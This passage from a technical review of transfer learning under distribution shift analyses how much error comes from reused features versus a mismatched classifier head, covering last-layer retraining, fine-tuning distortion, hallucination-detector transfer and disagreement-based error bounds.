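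Zhong and colleagues tested a neural-network version, ProjectionNet, on four image collections, including the camera-trap images from the American Southwest. With many target examples, fine-tuning the whole network gave higher accuracy than fitting a new linear head, in line with the theory. The distinction between stable and approximately stable features mattered less. At camera locations that supplied no training images, average accuracy was 52.4% with only the most stable features, 52.3% with the approximately stable ones added, and 47.9% with ordinary training. Fine-tuning from a badly initialised head can damage good features, and none of these theorems covers that case.

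### A head term that comes from another model's labels

The reused head may also be wrong because it learned from another model. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a linear student trained only on a teacher's predictions, not on true labels. This covers distillation, where a large model trains a small one, and weak-to-strong generalisation, where a weak model trains a stronger one. The input distribution stays the same throughout.

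Suppose that the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, and that the student and the teacher each see only some directions. Let Π_S be the projection onto the directions that the student can represent and Π_T⊥ the projection onto those that the teacher cannot. With unlimited data and the best possible teacher, the student's risk exceeds that of the same student trained on true labels by exactly

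½ ‖Π_S Π_T⊥ β‖²,

where the ½ appears because they halve the squared loss. Wu and colleagues call this the static alignment bias. It is the head term of the exact identity, since the features are the student's in both cases and only the head differs.

Suppose β = (1, 0.5, 0.2), the student receives the first two inputs, and the teacher receives the first and third. The student could use the second input, but the teacher's labels contain no information about it, which adds ½ × 0.25 = 0.125 to the head term. The student doesn't receive the third input, which adds ½ × 0.04 = 0.02 to the feature term whatever the labels are. If the teacher lacks only inputs that the student also lacks, the head term is zero.

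For finite data, Wu and colleagues bound the student's excess risk by three terms: the teacher error that the student inherits, the student's error in fitting the teacher's labels, and an alignment bias that more data cannot remove. The inherited error depends on how far the student's training has progressed, because gradient descent learns high-variance directions first. In the directions it has learned, the student inherits the teacher's error in full. In the others, the bound multiplies that error by a factor of order δ², where δ < ½ sets the cutoff between learned and unlearned directions.

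A student can do better than its teacher when the true rule uses only a few directions with large variance. If the student stops training early, it learns those directions and leaves out much of the teacher's noise in the others. Wu and colleagues prove that the student's expected risk is then lower than the teacher's, given enough teacher-labelled examples. The theorem assumes that both models can represent the true rule, which makes the alignment bias zero, so it doesn't apply to a teacher that lacks a relevant feature.

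In distillation the gain comes from the teacher's features. Suppose a model's i-th largest feature variance scales as i^(−α), with α = 2 for the teacher and α = 4 for the weaker student. When the true rule is spread evenly over the directions, the student's excess risk is larger after direct training on N true labels than after distillation, by a factor of order N^0.25. At N = 10,000 that factor is about ten, ignoring constants and logarithms. In experiments on estimating age from photographs, students learned better from a large vision model's predictions than from the true ages. The gain was larger for students whose feature variances fell off more steeply than the teacher's.

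## Retraining only the last layer: experiments that separate bad features from a bad head

In linear regression, a formula gives the feature term and the head term. For a deep network, researchers estimate them by last-layer retraining. They freeze the earlier layers, fit a new last layer to data that resemble the target, and measure how much of the error this removes.

Let ĥ be the new head and f_T a reference model built for the target. The excess error of the reused model is then

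R_T(h_P∘φ_P) − R_T(f_T) = [R_T(h_P∘φ_P) − R_T(ĥ∘φ_P)] + [R_T(ĥ∘φ_P) − R_T(f_T)].

The first bracket is the error that the new head recovers, which estimates the head mismatch. The second is the error that remains after retraining, which is attributed to the features. The equation only subtracts and adds the same number, so it also holds for error rates, whereas the exact linear identity needs squared loss. In the first section's example, the head accounted for 0.12 of the excess risk and the features for 0.03.

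The accuracy of these estimates depends on ĥ and f_T. A head ĥ fitted to few labels does worse than the best head, which inflates the estimated feature error. A weak reference model f_T makes the features look better than they are.

### When the background predicts the label

Waterbirds is a dataset of composite images for training models to tell landbirds from waterbirds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images, and the other 240 show a landbird over water or a waterbird over land. Bird type and background together define four groups. After ordinary training, which minimises the average loss, a network has an average accuracy of 98.1% but an accuracy of only 74.9% on its worst group. If a target distribution mixes the same four groups in other proportions, the network's error on it is a weighted average of the group errors, so it is at most 25.1%, the error on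 the worst group.

Either the network never learned to recognise birds well, or its head gives too much weight to the background. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) first tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. The worst-group accuracy of an ordinary network rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds from the start. A network trained without mismatched images went from 38.4% to 94%, so both networks had evidently learned what the birds look like.

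They then discarded the head and fitted a new one by logistic regression on validation images, with an equal number from each group. The reference model in the table is Group DRO, which trains the whole network to reduce the loss of the worst group and needs a group label for every training example. The CelebA task is to classify hair colour in celebrity photographs, and only 1% of the images show blond men. The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and negation words such as "never" are a misleading cue. The CivilComments task is to decide whether an online comment is toxic, and mentions of a demographic group are a misleading cue.

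| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Original head | New head | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

On three of the four datasets, the new head comes within about a point of the reference or beats it, so nearly all the measurable excess error came from the head. On MultiNLI, the new head recovers 8.8 of 11.8 points, leaving 3.0 attributable to the features. These figures don't measure the error that Group DRO still makes, about 30% in the worst group of CivilComments.

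A head is mismatched only relative to a particular target, and the original heads suited the proxy. On the training mixture, the new head reduces average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 92.1% to 87.2% on CivilComments, because the background helps prediction there.

Kirichenko and colleagues also found cases where the features were bad. They stacked two pictures in one image, with a handwritten 0 or 1 on top and a harder object below, and made the digit match the label in every training image. Networks trained on these images relied on the digit alone, and their worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new head recovered high accuracy when the lower picture was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a car or a truck. When the digit matched the label in only 99% of training images, a new head nearly reached the best possible accuracy in all three cases. A few counterexamples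 in the proxy data can therefore determine whether the features are good enough to keep.

Retraining the head is less effective against a preference for texture. When an image combines the shape of one category with the texture of another, a ResNet-50 (a standard image network) trained on the ImageNet photographs classifies by shape only 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this share to 34.0% by fitting a new head to restyled photographs with misleading textures. Training the whole network on the restyled photographs gives 81.4%. The new head closes only about a fifth of the gap, so the preference for texture lies mostly in the layers below the head.

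### Domains that supplied no training data

A change of group proportions is a mild shift, since the network has already seen every kind of image. In domain generalisation, a model trains on several domains, such as paintings, clip art and product pictures, and must then work in another, such as ordinary photographs. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the training domains, froze it, and fitted a new linear head to data that included labelled images from the test domain. They call this "cheating" because the benchmark forbids it, although they never trained on the images used for testing. For the reference model, they trained the whole network with the same access to labelled images from the test domain.

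The cheating head improved on the best methods of the time by about 10 to 15 percentage points. It usually came close to the reference and sometimes beat it, but fell about 5 points short on a few domains. In this measurement, only that gap can be attributed to the features, and it may overstate their error because a more flexible head could do better on the same features.

Rosenfeld and colleagues repeated the experiment with the pretrained network before fine-tuning, to check whether any large network has so many features that a linear head can fit almost anything on top of them. The cheating head did not reliably do well there, so the useful features came from ordinary training on the proxy domains. This agrees with the digit experiment of Johansson and colleagues, in which a new head repaired most of the damage from domain-adversarial training.

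Rosenfeld and colleagues infer that a small labelled sample from the target would be enough to retrain the head. The experiment shows how well a linear head on these features can perform, but not how many labels are needed to find that head.

They also tried to find a better head without target labels. Their method rescales and rotates each domain's features until they are uncorrelated with variance 1, then fits one head to all domains, requiring that a domain's average feature vector have no effect on the prediction. For a new domain, it uses the average of the training domains' adjustments. The adjustment is like the alignment map W, except that it connects two distributions under one network instead of two networks. On Office-Home, the method beat an ordinary head on the same features by about 3 points in each of the four styles. On VLCS, a collection of photographs from four sources,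 it did worse than the ordinary head on two of the four. The method thus achieved only a small part of the cheating head's improvement.

### The new head needs target-like labels

The measurement requires labelled data that resemble the target, which the ecologists do not have for night images. In 2023, researchers found that refitting the head on a held-out slice of the training data also improved worst-group accuracy, even though the slice was as unbalanced as the rest. This initially suggested that target-like data might not be needed.

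Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested why retraining the last layer on held-out data helps, using ResNet-50 on images and BERT on text. They first hypothesized that training squeezes the features of each class into a single point, so only held-out examples can be used to place the boundary. They found no sign of this squeezing within the usual length of training. The benefit depended on the balance of groups in the held-out data. A new head was no better than the old one when that balance matched the training data, but much better when the groups were more evenly balanced.

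The linear theory predicts this, since in the last section's example of a missing measurement, refitting on more daytime images would give the same wrong coefficient.

The methods that seemed to work without group labels rebalance the groups indirectly. One gives each class equal weight. In CelebA, about 15% of people are blond and 1% are blond men, so raising blond people to half the data raises blond men to about 3.3%. Another method weights each held-out example by exp(−γp), where p is the probability that the original model gives to the correct label. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.05 counts about 37 times as much as one of the same class with p = 0.95. The original model tends to misclassify waterbirds on land, so their share of the total weight rises. Hill and colleagues conclude that both methods help mainly because of this implicit balancing.

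The objection applies more to last-layer retraining as a repair than as a measurement. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that nearly all competing methods already use group-labelled validation data to choose their settings, and that the same labels are more useful for training the head. That is a fair answer on these benchmarks, but it doesn't help someone who has no target labels or doesn't know which cue will fail.

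Some shifts are also better handled by retraining layers far below the head. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Lee, 2022) found in experiments on seven real-world tasks that the best layers to retrain depend on the type of shift. For corrupted images, retraining only the first few layers worked best.

### How a mismatched head damages good features

So far the features have stayed frozen, but developers more often use full fine-tuning, in which they attach a new head with random weights to a pretrained network and train all the layers together. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared this with linear probing, which trains only the head. They explain the difference with a two-layer linear network.

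A version with two measurements shows the mechanism. Let an animal's weight be y = x₁ + x₂, measured as before from the averages, and let x₂ be the brightness of its eyes. By day x₂ does not vary, so it is always 0. The network computes one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and multiplies it by a head v. Pretraining has produced perfect features, b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the right head is v = 1. Linear probing on daytime images finds v = 1 and makes no errors by day or at night. Fine-tuning from v = 0 goes as follows:

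1. The gradient for b₂ is proportional to x₂, which is 0 in every daytime image, so b₂ stays at 1.
2. The head v and the coefficient b₁ both grow to fit the daytime data. When training takes very small steps, v² − b₁² keeps its initial value, which is −1.
3. Training stops when the daytime predictions are right, which means vb₁ = 1. Together with v² − b₁² = −1 this gives b₁ ≈ 1.272 and v ≈ 0.786.

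The final model predicts x₁ + 0.786x₂. It is perfect by day, but at night its excess risk is 4 × 0.214² ≈ 0.18 if x₂ has a variance of 4, as in the last section. This excess risk arises because the head settled at a value that suits the changed b₁, while b₂ still requires the old value.

By the exact linear identity, this 0.18 is the sum of a feature term of 0.05 and a head term of 0.13. The feature term was zero before fine-tuning. No head on the fine-tuned features can restore the 1 to 1 ratio between the two coefficients, so fine-tuning has turned part of the initial head mismatch into feature error. The two terms describe only the finished model, so a researcher who froze this network and refitted the head would blame the features for 0.05 of excess risk that a bad starting head had caused.

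Fine-tuning does more damage when it starts from a worse head. Fine-tuning from v = 2 ends at x₁ + 1.82x₂, with an excess risk of about 2.7 at night. Fine-tuning from v = 1 changes nothing, because the daytime error is already zero.

In the general case, Kumar and colleagues measure the mismatch between the starting head v₀ and the right head v* by |(v₀ᵀv*)² − (v*ᵀv*)²|. In the example this is 1 for v₀ = 0 and 3 for v₀ = 2. They prove a lower bound on the target error of fine-tuning that grows with this mismatch. The bound applies when the training inputs leave enough directions of the input space unexplored, and it holds throughout training, so stopping early can't bring the error below it. The bound weakens as the pretrained features get worse, and for poor features it is negative and therefore vacuous.

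With nearly perfect features, linear probing has a much smaller target error than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning has the smaller error on the proxy because, unlike linear probing, it can correct the remaining flaws in the features. This suggests fitting the head first and then fine-tuning the whole network from that head. Kumar and colleagues prove that this two-stage method has no target error if the pretrained features are perfect, but they give no upper bound on its target error when the features are imperfect.

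They tested all three methods on ten shifts, with networks pretrained on large image collections. The labelled training data came only from the proxy.

| Average accuracy (%) | In distribution (proxy) | Out of distribution (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Linear probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten targets. The two exceptions were datasets whose makers had tried to copy the proxy as closely as possible. Three targets account for most of the average difference. On DomainNet, where the proxy consists of sketches and the target consists of photographs, paintings and clip art, fine-tuning reached 55.5% and linear probing 79.7%. On two variants of ImageNet, linear probing led by about 18 points. The two-stage method was the best or within the margin of error of the best on all ten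 targets.

Other checks support the explanation. When Kumar and colleagues used target accuracy to decide when to stop training, fine-tuning still averaged only 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing. With a pretrained network that had weaker features, fine-tuning was more accurate on the target than linear probing, at 71% against 66%, as the theory predicts. On images of animals, fine-tuning moved the proxy features by an average distance of 0.0188 and the target features by 0.0167, while the two-stage method moved both about 20 times less. The theory attributes the damage to a difference between how far the proxy and target features move, but under fine-tuning that difference is only about 12%. In real networks, the target features move too. This evidence supports the theory less strongly than the accuracies do.

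The lesson applies whenever a new head is randomly initialized. LoRA, which fine-tunes language models by training small added matrices, commonly avoids the problem by keeping the pretrained output layer frozen.

### Shift size times head weight

If the features are fixed and the data change, the weights of the head determine how much the change matters. Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *GRIT*, turn this into a bound for a linear head w on frozen features with logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy. They assume that the feature space divides into stable directions, in which the rule linking features to labels never changes, and unstable directions U. For Waterbirds, the stable directions would describe the bird and the unstable ones the background. The bound is

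R_T(w) ≤ R_P(w) + C(w) + ρ·‖P_U w‖.

C(w) is the change in risk that comes from a new distribution of the stable features, for instance when small birds become more common. P_U w is the part of the head in the unstable directions. The shift moves the features by at most ρ (as a root mean square) along any unstable direction.

The last term comes from the Lipschitz argument of the first section. The slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1, so if the unstable features of an image move by Δ, its loss changes by at most |wᵀΔ|. Only the unstable part of w contributes to this product, and the average of |wᵀΔ| is at most ρ‖P_U w‖. If ρ = 3 and the head has a weight of 0.5 on the background, the term is 1.5. That is more than log 2 ≈ 0.69, the risk of a model that always gives both classes equal probability, so the bound is vacuous. With a weight of 0.05, the term is 0.15.

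Because of this term, the same background shift is harmless for one head and very harmful for another. The term also suggests a repair that needs no target labels, namely finding the unstable directions and removing them. Bai and colleagues do this with pairs of inputs that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the same bird over land and over water. They compute the difference between the two feature vectors in each pair, find the few directions in which these differences vary most, and remove those directions before fitting the head. The error from estimating the directions shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of pairs. It also depends on the noise in the pairs and on how strongly the least visible unstable direction appears in them.

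The experiments use frozen features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. On a version of Waterbirds with 240 pairs, an ordinary head had a worst-group accuracy of 52.7%, and a Group DRO head on the same features had 79.8%. Because the features were identical, head mismatch accounts for at least 27 points of the ordinary head's worst-group error, so last-layer retraining evidently still matters for features from this kind of large-scale pretraining. Removing the unstable directions raised the ordinary head to 70.1%, closing about two thirds of the gap, but raised the Group DRO head only slightly, to 81.9%.

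Pairs of examples give information only about the directions in which they differ. In UrbanCars, both the background and a nearby object are misleading cues for the type of car. An ordinary head had a worst-group accuracy of 20.4%. The method of Bai and colleagues reached 56.7% with 256 pairs that varied only the background, 43.8% with 256 pairs that varied only the object, and 71.9% with 128 pairs of each kind.

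The pairs did not fully remove the need for target-like labels. For Waterbirds and UrbanCars, Bai and colleagues used validation data with group labels to choose the number of directions to remove and the other settings. Someone without such data would have to guess how many directions to remove. If the guess is too low, the head can still use an unstable direction, and Bai and colleagues prove that its target risk can then grow without limit. If the guess is too high, the head loses information that would have helped on every distribution.

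### Carrying detectors from one domain to another

The same questions arise when detecting a language model's hallucinations, which are false answers that the model presents as fact. A linear classifier on the model's internal activations can often detect them. The frozen language model supplies the features, and the classifier is the head. Classifiers trained on one kind of question often do worse on another, and collecting labelled answers for each new domain is expensive.

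Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection*, combine detectors from several proxy domains with one trained on a few target labels. For each domain, they find the main directions in which the activations of correct and incorrect answers to the same question differ, and fit a logistic regression in these directions. They map every detector back into the full activation space so that they all score the same vectors. The final score is a weighted average, with non-negative weights that sum to 1.

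They fit these weights to the target labels by cross-fitting, so the target detector scores only questions it was not trained on. Scoring its own training questions would make it look better than it is and give it too much weight relative to the detectors from other domains.

To analyse the method, Li and colleagues replace logistic regression with linear regression and split the error in the coefficients of each proxy detector into three parts:

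- the shift, the difference between the correct coefficients in the proxy domain and in the target domain
- the representation bias, the error from keeping only a few directions of the activations
- the estimation error, from fitting the detector to a finite sample.

In the terms used so far, the shift is conditional shift and the representation bias corresponds to the feature term. As the amount of proxy data grows, the estimation error goes to zero, but both of these remain.

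Suppose the correct coefficient for one direction in activation space is 1.0 in the target domain and 1.2 in the proxy domain. Keeping only a few directions changes the proxy coefficient to 1.1, and estimating it from a finite sample changes it to 1.15. The total error of 0.15 is the sum of a shift of 0.2, a bias of −0.1 and an estimation error of 0.05. Unlike the two squares in the exact linear identity, these parts can be positive or negative, so they can cancel. Errors can also cancel between detectors. If a second detector has a coefficient of 0.9, weighting the first by 0.4 and the second by 0.6 gives 1.0.

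With unlimited data, the combined detector in this linear analysis is never worse than the target detector alone, because it can put all its weight on the target detector. It is strictly better if mixing in the proxy detectors cancels some of the target detector's representation bias.

The experiments used five open-weight language models with about 7 billion parameters each, six question-answering datasets and seven areas of mathematics. Li and colleagues measured accuracy by the AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, where guessing gives 50%. With 25 labelled target questions, combining detectors raised the average AUROC by 6.8 points for hallucinations, from about 74 to 81, and by 8.4 points for wrong steps in mathematical reasoning. In the hallucination test, each question had three wordings with five answers each, so the 25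 questions gave 375 labelled answers. Labelling them takes little effort when reference answers exist and a program can do it, as in these experiments, but more if people have to check every answer.

The gain from combining detectors shrank as the number of target labels grew. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it was 4.3 points with 25 labelled questions, 2.0 with 100 and 0.1 with all the labelled questions, and the learned weights shifted from the proxy detectors towards the target detector. The gain also depended on the features. When Li and colleagues built the detectors from statistics of the model's attention instead of its activations, combining them added only 1.6 points with 25 questions.

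## Computing a bound on real data: worst-case heads and task relatedness

Last-layer retraining can measure head mismatch only with labelled target data. The ecologists have no night labels, but they want a number that the night error is unlikely to exceed. The classical bound can't supply one without λ. Some recent methods produce numbers on real data, but they require an extra assumption or some target labels.

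### One fixed head and one worst-case head

Let h be the deployed classifier and y* the rule that gives every image its correct label. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, define the disagreement discrepancy of two classifiers as the rate at which they disagree on the target minus the rate at which they disagree on the proxy:

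Δ(h, h′) = R_T(h, h′) − R_P(h, h′).

Disagreement with y* is the same thing as error, so R_T(h) = R_P(h) + Δ(h, y*) holds by definition. The last term is simply the increase in error from proxy to target. Since nobody knows y* on the night images, Rosenfeld and Garg put a deliberately unfavourable classifier in its place:

1. Freeze the network and the deployed head.
2. Train a second head, the critic, on the same features or on the deployed head's scores for each class (its logits). The training loss pushes the critic to agree with h on proxy data and to disagree with h on unlabelled target data.
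3. Measure both disagreement rates on held-out data and subtract.
4. Add the result to the proxy error of h, plus an allowance for the size of the samples.

Maximum classifier discrepancy also trains heads to disagree on target data, but then updates the network to reduce the disagreement. Here the network stays fixed, and the disagreement is only measured.

The assumption that replaces λ is Δ(h, y*) ≤ Δ(h, h′), where h′ is the trained critic. In words, the error of h rises by no more than it would if the critic were always right. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

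R_T(h) ≤ R_P(h) + Δ(h, h′) + √[(n_P + 4n_T) log(1/δ) / (2 n_P n_T)],

with the first two terms on the right measured on n_P held-out proxy examples and n_T held-out target examples. For 5,000 of each and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.039. The corresponding term in the classical bound was about 9.7 for the product reviews. The difference arises because h and h′ are both fixed before anyone touches the held-out data, so the allowance has to cover only two classifiers and not a whole class.

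Fixing h also makes the discrepancy smaller. Suppose heads are thresholds on one feature, whose values are spread evenly between −1 and 1 for daytime images and between 0 and 4 for night images, and h labels everything above 0 "deer". Heads with thresholds at 1 and 4 disagree on no daytime images and 75% of night images, so half the HΔH-divergence is 0.75. The worst critic for h labels everything "boar". It disagrees with h on half the daytime images and all the night images, so Δ is 0.5.

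In the tall-outline example, the worst of the four possible critics for the head "tall means deer" is "always boar", which disagrees with it on the tall outlines. Δ is 0.18, equal to half the divergence, so the bound is 0.38, the same as the classical bound without λ. Error actually rises by 0.02 under covariate shift and falls by 0.06 under label shift, so the assumption holds in both cases. When the outlines are reversed, error rises by 0.80 and the bound fails.

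Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that, apart from sampling error, their assumption is equivalent to the bound. The assumption is useful because one can judge whether it is plausible. They argue that the critic was chosen to make h look bad and the true labels were not. They also rely on the last-layer experiments, in which a linear head on proxy-trained features often came close to the best target accuracy. If some critic has a joint error of λ, the true increase in error can exceed that of the worst possible critic by at most λ. The assumption is therefore safest where a good shared head exists, which is also where the classical bound works best.

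### How often the bound held, and how tightly

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method with δ = 0.01 on 11 image datasets, with images that include everyday objects, satellite pictures and tissue scans. In the table, "gap" is the average distance between the estimate and the true target error in percentage points, and "held" is the share of cases in which the true error did not exceed the estimate. The last row shows results for the confidence-threshold estimator of Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues from the first section.

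| | Gap, ordinary features | Held | Gap, domain-adversarial features | Held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic on features | 28.1 | 100% | 19.2 | 100% |
| Critic on logits | 15.0 | 98.9% | 9.4 | 75.0% |
| Critic on logits, no sample allowance | 8.3 | 75.6% | 6.4 | 41.7% |
| Confidence threshold | 6.7 | 30.0% | 8.4 | 18.3% |

A classifier with a true target error of 25% would thus typically get a bound of about 40% from logits and 53% from features. The confidence threshold comes closer on average but usually underestimates the error. Rosenfeld and Garg also shifted its estimates upwards by an amount learned on the other datasets. Aiming for 95% coverage, they reached 94.4% with an average gap of 15.0 points, the same as the critic's. When the shifted estimates failed, they were still almost 9 points too low on average, compared with 0.1 points for the critic's failures.

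Part of the gap comes from small samples. Some targets have only 68 images, and for these targets the allowance alone is 0.19 with 5,000 proxy images.

When target labels are available, they can confirm the assumption afterwards. If the measured target error is so far below the bound that sampling error cannot explain the difference, the assumption must have held. Among ordinary networks and targets with at least 500 images, this was true for 55.7% of shifts with critics on features and 25.7% with critics on logits. The test is inconclusive for the other shifts.

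The weaker results for domain-adversarial features were predictable. A rule that predicts night when h and the critic disagree and day when they agree is a domain classifier with accuracy (1 + Δ)/2. If training holds every such classifier to at most 55% accuracy, Δ is at most 0.10, whatever the true error is. In the one-dimensional example of Zhao and colleagues, the feature distributions are identical, so Δ is 0 for every critic and the bound is 0, although the true error is 1.

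### Finding a worse critic, or a milder one

A disagreement rate changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't maximise it directly. Rosenfeld and Garg use cross-entropy to encourage agreement on proxy data. To encourage disagreement on target data, they use the loss log(1 + exp(s_y − s̄)), where s_y is the critic's score for the label that h chose and s̄ is its average score for the other labels. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that, with more than two classes, combining these losses can fail to find the largest discrepancy even with unlimited data.

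The reason is that the 2023 loss makes the critic switch from disagreeing with h to agreeing at the wrong threshold. Suppose a kind of image is r times as common on the proxy as on the target. Disagreeing with h on it raises Δ whenever r is below 1, but with K classes the 2023 loss makes the critic agree once r exceeds K/(2K − 2), which is 0.56 for ten classes. If such images make up 8% of the proxy and 10% of the target, r is 0.8, so the critic agrees and Δ comes out 0.02 too small. This makes the bound tighter but less safe. Marchant and colleagues replace the target loss with −log(1 − p_y), where p_y is the probability that the critic gives to h's label. This moves the threshold to 1 for any number of classes.

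Their proof lets the critic be any function, but the critics used in practice are linear heads, so the experiments matter more here. Marchant and colleagues repeated the 2023 tests on the same 11 datasets, with 130 combinations of shift and model. The new loss gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of them, and the number of violated bounds among domain-adversarial models fell from 13 to 6. Rosenfeld and Garg had found violation rates at or below δ for ordinary networks. In the replication, the bounds from both losses were violated more often than δ allows when δ was small, so a stated confidence of 99% is somewhat too high.

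Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, think the critics are too pessimistic. Where proxy and target inputs overlap, the training loss pushes the critic both to agree and to disagree, so the critic may disagree more than necessary. They train a domain classifier and give less weight to disagreement on target inputs that look like proxy inputs. On several real datasets, their bounds were tighter than the originals and remained reliable.

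This also assumes that the probability of an input lying in the overlap and h getting it wrong is no higher on the target than on the proxy. In the tall-outline example, both kinds of outline are common by day and at night, so all images lie in the overlap and the bound drops from 0.38 to 0.20. But under covariate shift the night error is 0.22, which exceeds the bound. The assumption fails because tall outlines, on which the classifier errs more often, are more common at night. For a safe limit, the change by Marchant and colleagues is better, since a larger discrepancy can only make the bound safer.

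Mishra and Liu also cover the case where the labelling rule changes between proxy and target, which brings λ back as a separate term. They add that λ is zero when the rule is the same on both, but this also requires a critic that can represent the rule. In the outline example, λ_φ was at least 0.34 even though the rule for images never changes.

### Transforming a reference task into the target task

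The methods so far assume that proxy and target have the same classes. Mehra, Zhang and Hamm (2023), in *Understanding the Transferability of Representations via Task-Relatedness*, a paper published at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, drop this requirement. They keep a pretrained network frozen and bound the cross-entropy of a new head h_T trained on the target. The comparison point is a reference task, any labelled task for which a head h_R on the same network exists. They transform this task towards the target in three steps:

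1. Reweight the reference classes, so that irrelevant ones count less. C(y) is the new frequency of class y divided by the old one.
2. Translate reference labels into target labels with a matrix B of probabilities. "Wolf" might become "dog" with probability 1.
3. Move the features with an invertible linear map A, and let the head undo the map before predicting. This step leaves the loss unchanged.

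Their bound is

R_T(h_T) ≤ E_R[C(y) · ℓ(h_R(z), y)] + H + τ · W,

where E_R is the average over the reference task and z the features. The first term is the reweighted reference loss. The second, H, is the label mismatch, the entropy of the target label once the reference label is known. It is 0 if every reference class maps to a single target class. A reference class with a fifth of the total weight that maps to either of two target classes with equal probability adds 0.2 × log 2 ≈ 0.14. In the last term, W is the Wasserstein distance between the transformed reference features and the target features, measured within each class and averaged, and τ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss.

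Since h_T is the best head for the target, its loss is at most that of the transformed reference head. Moving the transformed head from the transformed reference data to the target data increases its loss by at most τ · W, and the other two terms come from the three steps.

The bound therefore has no head term and does not limit the target risk of the old head. If the features in the one-dimensional example of Zhao and colleagues are first centred on zero, multiplying them by −1 turns the proxy data into the target data, and W becomes 0. A W of 0 correctly predicts that a new head will work on these features, although the old head gets every target input wrong.

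Measuring W within each class requires target labels. When these are unavailable, Mehra and colleagues use the transformed reference head's predictions instead, but wrong predictions can make the measured distance too small.

They report both the bound and the measured loss for tasks involving handwritten or photographed digits. MNIST and USPS contain handwritten digits, MNIST-M has coloured versions of the MNIST digits, and SVHN has photographed house numbers.

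| Network | Reference | Target | Bound | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, trained on MNIST | MNIST | USPS | 2.80 | 1.23 |
| CLIP | MNIST | USPS | 2.46 | 2.02 |
| CLIP | SVHN | USPS | 2.66 | 2.02 |
| CLIP | MNIST | MNIST-M | 2.48 | 2.20 |
| CLIP | SVHN | MNIST-M | 2.65 | 2.20 |

All five bounds are vacuous because they exceed log 10 ≈ 2.30, the cross-entropy of a head that gives all ten digits equal probability. Mehra and colleagues describe the bound as tight, and the gaps for CLIP are small, but the measured losses for CLIP are also close to 2.30 because the heads are trained with a penalty that keeps τ near 0.02. A small τ shrinks the Wasserstein term but prevents the head from making confident predictions, which raises the loss even when most predictions are correct. Raising τ lowers the measured loss and widens the gap.

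The measure also depends less on the meaning of the labels than its name suggests. Mehra and colleagues fixed B to a random matching of classes in most experiments. Matching the digits correctly improved the bound by only 0.10 from MNIST to USPS and 0.17 from USPS to MNIST.

It does better at ranking networks. To speed up the computation, Mehra and colleagues replaced the Wasserstein distance with a comparison of means and covariances, so the result was no longer a bound. Across five pretrained networks and three target datasets, its average correlation with accuracy after full fine-tuning was −0.82, where −1 would be perfect. An older score called LEEP, for which +1 is perfect, reached 0.90. When they used predicted labels instead of true ones, the correlation stayed strong on two of the datasets but weakened from −0.72 to −0.16 on pictures of aircraft.

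### Feature overlap and task complexity

Gao (2026), in *Unified Structural Factors for Transfer Learning Generalization with PAC-Bayesian Guarantees*, proposes two quantities that need no target labels. The feature overlap rate (FOR) is the average share of a target feature vector's squared length that lies in the subspace spanned by the proxy features. The effective task complexity (ETC) is the entropy of the proportions in which the target mixes several hidden subtasks. Three equally common subtasks give log 3 ≈ 1.10. The proposed bound is

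R_T ≤ R_P + α(1 − FOR) + β · ETC + √[(KL(q‖p) + log(2√n/δ)) / (2n)].

The last term comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the average risk of heads drawn at random from a distribution q. The term grows with the KL divergence of q from a distribution p chosen before seeing the n training examples. The constant α combines the steepness of the loss, the steepness of the head and the largest feature length, and the constant β accounts for the effect of the subtasks.

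The proof doesn't establish this inequality. It derives a term proportional to √(1 − FOR) and then replaces the root with 1 − FOR as if that were larger, but 1 − FOR is smaller than its root when FOR is between 0 and 1. With FOR = 0.78, the root is 0.47 and the replacement is 0.22. Gao calls the linear form a simplification and adds the ETC term on heuristic grounds.

A more serious problem is that neither quantity measures conditional shift. Suppose the only feature is 1 for deer and −1 for boar by day, and the reverse at night. The day and night features span the same line, so FOR is 1, and with a single subtask ETC is 0. A head with a risk of 0 by day has a risk of 1 at night, but the bound approaches 0 as n grows.

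For six pairs of language tasks, Gao fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, on one task and tested it on the other without further training. Gao reports that in a linear regression, FOR and ETC together explained 83% of the variance in target risk, while the Wasserstein distance explained 9%. The six rows of data in the paper don't reproduce these figures. A straight line fitted to those rows explains 94% of the variance with FOR alone, 96% with ETC alone and 92% with the Wasserstein distance, so the older Wasserstein measure does nearly as well.

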